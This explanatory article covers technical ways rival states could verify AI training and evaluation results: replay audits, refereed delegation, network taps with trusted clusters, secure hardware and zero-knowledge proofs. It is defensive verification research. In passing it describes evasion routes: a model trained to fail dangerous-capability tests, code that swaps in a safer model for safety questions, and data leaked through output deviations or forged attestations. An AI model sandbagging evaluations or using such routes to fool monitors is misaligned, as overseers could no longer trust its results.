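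The company records a hash for every training step and regularly saves a checkpoint. Each checkpoint must contain the complete state of the training run, including the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because the weights alone are not enough to continue the run exactly. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the company has finished training and sealed the whole record. If there is a checkpoint every 20 steps and the auditor picks step 57, it loads the checkpoint from step 40 and replays the next 17 steps.

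The auditor concentrates on steps where the reported loss or the size of the weight update looks unusual. The company could have invented those figures, so they are used only to choose steps, and the replay is used to check whether the record is true. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the most suspicious group of steps included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. For two kinds of learning-rate change, the method cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% compared with choosing steps uniformly at random. When skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group, the audit took 38% longer.

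Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so exact replay can work for fine-tuning as well as inference. But a replay shows only that the company trained on the declared data. If the model learned from that data to fail dangerous-capability tests, every step would still match, and somebody would have to read the data to find out. The auditor also sees the model, checkpoints and data unencrypted. A client may allow this for its own model, but a rival state would not.

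### A referee who recomputes one step

When two parties run the same computation and get different results, they can settle the dispute through refereed delegation. They search for the first step where they differ, and a referee recomputes only that step. *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) applies this method to machine learning.

Both parties save a hash of the computation's state after every step. They start from the same state and end in different ones, so they must diverge at some first step. To find it, the referee compares their hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the divergence came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Each further comparison halves the remaining range. For a test with a million tokens, 20 comparisons are enough to find the token where they diverge, and nine more would find the operation within that token's forward pass, if the pass has up to 512 operations.

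The referee then performs one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, and checks which party's result was correct. It needs only that operation's inputs. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in bf16 takes up about 34 megabytes, while the whole model may take up hundreds of gigabytes. The referee can therefore use a slow method. Badash and colleagues' GPU simulator would need years to replay a whole test, but it multiplied matrices of this size in under a minute.

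Refereed delegation assumes that at least one of the parties is honest and that honest computers agree in every bit. If they didn't, the search would find the first harmless rounding difference. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that *Verde* gets identical results on several NVIDIA GPUs by fixing the order of the arithmetic and using 32-bit numbers. Both parties also need the complete inputs, so the method doesn't by itself keep the owner's weights or the inspectorate's test items secret.

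### A data centre that both states trust

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that rival states could build a data centre that both trust not to leak their secrets. A verifier could repeat some of a developer's self-reported evaluations there and check that the results agree. More secure chips, strict limits on how much data can leave, and resident staff with little outside contact could help both sides trust the data centre. The report estimates that developing this would take one to six years and might require new AI chips. It also warns that the verifier might have trouble confirming that the model brought to the data centre was the right one.

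The replay itself should be the easier part. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why an honest repetition of inference might differ from the original: random sampling, experts shared among requests, the order of addition, overflow, different rounding rules and hardware errors. They conclude that all six have fairly simple remedies that don't need significant research.

Their simplest remedy for differences caused by the order of addition is to run the model in integers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, unless a running total exceeds the largest number the format can hold and the hardware caps it. If the cap is 127, for example, (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. Hardware that wraps around to the lowest number instead avoids this. Batch-invariant kernels and batch logs now let the parties keep the model's usual 16-bit format, which is better for an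 evaluation because converting the weights to integers would slightly change the model under test.

Baker and colleagues also describe an attack that exact replay would not detect. A developer could submit inference code that switches to a safer model for questions about safety. The verifier would run the same code and get the same answers. To catch this, someone has to inspect the code or require it to reproduce intermediate values that only the declared model would compute.

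### Hashes outside, evidence inside

Cankaya's architecture, described in a 2026 working draft, does not require a computer that both states trust. It assumes that each state has machines that it trusts, and that the two can jointly inspect simple parts such as glass fibres. The state under inspection is called the prover, and its data never leaves its building.

Network taps on the cables entering and leaving a group of AI servers copy all the traffic and hash it in small pieces, without interpreting the contents. Cankaya and colleagues explain how the prover can make sure that only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, which the prover compares with hashes of its own stored traffic. Equipment controlled by the prover also re-sends the outgoing signal at fixed times, so that the tap can't hide a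 message in the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment hasn't altered the hashes.

The prover keeps the original traffic and a list of what each stretch contains. At any later date, the verifier can pick hashes at random and challenge the prover to produce the matching data. The prover feeds the data, the weights and details such as the batch sizes into an isolated room with at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree.

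The clusters need fast GPUs, which are too complicated for anyone to prove free of hidden flaws, so Cankaya pairs them with a much simpler computer that the relevant side trusts. This computer gives the GPU the recorded inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised GPU can't copy the answer and has to do the computation to pass.

Because all the clusters must agree, either side can block a result by making its own cluster disagree. Each disagreement would trigger an investigation, so a state couldn't do this often without attracting suspicion. A hostile cluster could also leak one bit of information to the outside each time it chose to disagree. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

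Bit-exact replay prevents the prover from leaking data through small deviations in the output, which a less exact check would have to accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with a good statistical check, the prover could still hide about 0.1 bits per token in these deviations. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

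Nobody has yet built the full system. Cankaya and colleagues say that their tap still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Commercial equipment gives some reason for optimism, since Deutsche Börse already uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. But Cankaya and colleagues list basic open questions, such as how to install and power the devices securely, and how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile state couldn't suppress. The taps also monitor only the data centres they are attached to, so a state with a secret data centre could run as many unreported tests there as it liked.

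### The 41% dispute, step by step

A single evaluation needs far less equipment than the surveillance of every AI data centre in a country. Cankaya suggests that the room for the replay could be as small as three server racks. In the 41% dispute, the inspectorate ran the test on the owner's model, so the roles differ somewhat from those in Cankaya's design. If the owner and the inspectorate belonged to rival states, they could proceed like this:

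1. Before the test, the owner publishes a hash of the weights, and the inspectorate publishes hashes of the test items and grading code. They agree on the prompt template, engine and settings, and then generate the joint seed.
2. The inspectorate runs the test in a guarded room in the owner's building. The weights stay in the building, and the inspectors bring in the test items on an encrypted drive. A tap on every cable sends hashes to both sides.
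3. The software encrypts the run record with a key that it splits in two, as *EigenAI* does among several servers. Each side takes one half of the key and a full copy of the encrypted record, so neither can read the record alone or destroy the only copy.
4. The owner disputes the score, and both sides enter their halves of the key into the three clusters. A side that refuses loses the dispute.
5. Each cluster checks the hashes, regenerates all 1,000 answers and grades them. The test is small enough that there is no need to rely on a sample.
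6. The clusters compare their results and release only what the two sides agreed to disclose, for example "match, 410" or "mismatch at item 212, 409".

| | Owner | Inspectorate | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds them | Sees a hash | Sees a hash |
| Test items and grading code | Sees a hash | Holds them | Sees a hash |
| Run record | Encrypted copy, half the key | Encrypted copy, half the key | Nothing |
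| Replay | Supplies one cluster | Supplies one cluster | Supplies one cluster |
| Result | Match or mismatch, score, item numbers | The same | The same |

During the replay, every cluster, including the one the other side supplied, holds the weights and test items in readable form. Both sides would have to guard the room until they had wiped or destroyed the storage. Cankaya describes a way to check a wipe by filling the memory with random data, then requesting random samples of it to confirm that nothing else could fit. For a large group of servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives.

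The owner can confirm that the model gave the recorded answers to the committed items, but it can't judge whether the items were fair because they are kept secret from it. As a compromise, the third party could read the items and report only whether they fit an agreed description of the test.

### Deciding what a mismatch means

A mismatch could result from cheating, a hardware fault or a software error, and Cankaya warns that the mismatch alone does not show which. If the prover can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection won't deter cheating. But a verifier that treats every malfunction as a violation will make false accusations, which will destroy the agreement.

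The pattern across the clusters narrows down the cause:

- If the data doesn't match its published hash, somebody changed or lost the record after the test. Cankaya counts this as an outright failure by whoever was keeping it.
- If one cluster disagrees with the other two, the problem is probably in that cluster. The search from refereed delegation could find the first operation where it differs.
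- If all three clusters agree with each other but not with the record, something went wrong during the original run. Either somebody edited an answer or used an undeclared setting, or the original machine made an error.

The last case, a momentary fault in the original GPU, is the hardest because it leaves nothing to reproduce. Such faults are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found up to one and up to thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, a test that took 100 device-hours would have such an error about once in 330,000 runs. These averages can mislead, because one defective part can fail repeatedly. *EigenAI* reports that faulty memory caused some of its own mismatches, and it now requires operators to turn on error correction. A single mismatch could therefore be an accident, but random memory errors could not plausibly explain ten mismatches that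 all turned failures into passes.

The two sides can correct the score without deciding who was to blame. With a joint seed and a deterministic engine, the agreed test has only one correct set of answers, which the three clusters have computed. If the replay gives 409 passes and the record has 410, the correct score is 409. *EigenAI* applies the same principle when it replaces a disputed output with the committee's. Blame matters only for penalties, so the two sides can correct the score before the investigation ends.

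Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly intrusive responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those in some arms control treaties. It can then investigate the suspicious area more closely, for example by testing the original machine's memory and replaying other tests that ran on it. If that doesn't resolve the question, the software can disclose more detail, and a growing number of people can inspect the evidence directly, starting with the prover's own staff. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some computers during the investigation. Repeated ambiguous incidents could also bring partial penalties, so that a state can't hide a large violation among many small ones.

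The two sides need to agree on these steps before the test, when neither knows which side they will favour. They also need to agree on whether the extra safeguards apply during a dispute. The inspectorate has little reason to hurry if they do, and the owner gains from every delay if it can release the model without them. A deadline for each stage would limit both problems. Cankaya also calls for testing the system to learn which false alarms it typically produces and what causes them.

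### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can make the replay unnecessary. The test runs inside an enclave, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and weights it ran. If the verifier trusts the attestation, it doesn't need to repeat the test, so the arithmetic doesn't have to be deterministic. The enclave can also keep the weights hidden from the inspectorate and the test items hidden from the model's owner.

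Using the GPU's protected mode is the easiest of the alternatives today. *IMMACULATE* cites a slowdown of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100. However, only certain NVIDIA GPUs have this mode, and the paper points out that services built on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia or Huawei's Ascend chips would need a costly redesign.

The main weakness is that whoever has the machine can attack it physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that NVIDIA did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret attestation keys from Intel processors. They showed that an attacker could use such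 keys to make an AI workload appear to be running under NVIDIA's protection when it wasn't. A few weeks earlier, another group had used a $50 circuit board to break Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with older memory, in an attack called Battering RAM.

States have more resources than university researchers, and they could also tamper with chips before delivery. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even under an electron microscope. In the 41% dispute, the server is in the owner's building, so the inspectorate could rely on an attestation only if its inspectors had guarded the machine throughout. The attestation would then add some protection, but the inspectorate would be relying mostly on its guards.

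### Proving the result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. For a model, the statement is roughly "I know weights w that match the published hash and produce the output y from the prompt x". The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, without handling the weights or having to trust the prover's chips.

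The time needed to create proofs is still a serious obstacle. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1,000 answers of that length would take about nine days on one GPU, or a little over two hours on 100 GPUs. zkLLM's proving time grows with roughly the square root of the model's size, which suggests about half an hour per answer for a 70-billion-parameter model, though this extrapolation is risky. The system in *Seal, Then Sample* needed 13.9 hours for a model of that size, mostly for integer arithmetic.

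Systems of this kind compute with integers and do not directly reproduce how a GPU rounds 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so the output they prove may differ from the recorded one. Cankaya describes including an exact emulation of the GPU's rounding in a proof as an open problem. The inspectorate could instead run the original test in integers, but it would then be testing a slightly different model from the one the owner plans to release.

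*IMMACULATE* works around this by having the server prove how far its committed logits were from those of an ideal, full-precision model, instead of proving the exact output. The server has to do this for only a few randomly chosen requests, which reduces a commercial service's throughput by about 1%. The system is designed to detect providers that cheat on at least 10% of requests. In one example, about 3,000 checks are enough even though each has only a 1% chance of recognising a false response. If only ten of the inspectorate's 1,000 answers were false, the same formula would require about 30,000 checks, 30 times the number of answers in the test.

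Zero-knowledge proofs would also expose one of the two secrets. Whoever creates the proof needs both the weights and the prompts, so an owner who creates it sees the test items. That may be acceptable after the test, when the weights are fixed, but the inspectorate couldn't use the same items again. The verifier usually learns the model's architecture, because standard proof systems build it into the statement they prove.

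| Method | What the parties have to trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on separately trusted clusters | Their own computers, the guards and the seals on the room | Three replays, plus the room and inspectors | The replay works; nobody has tested the complete arrangement |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody tampered with the machine | About 20% more time on an H100 | Available, but weak against an attacker with physical access |
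| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | Minutes to hours per answer | Demonstrated on models of up to 70 billion parameters, without exact GPU rounding |

If two rival states needed an exact answer within the next year, replay on separately trusted clusters would be the most realistic choice. It depends more on physical access than on new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The political condition is harder to meet, because the model's owner would have to let foreign inspectors, and computers it doesn't trust, into a room with the weights.
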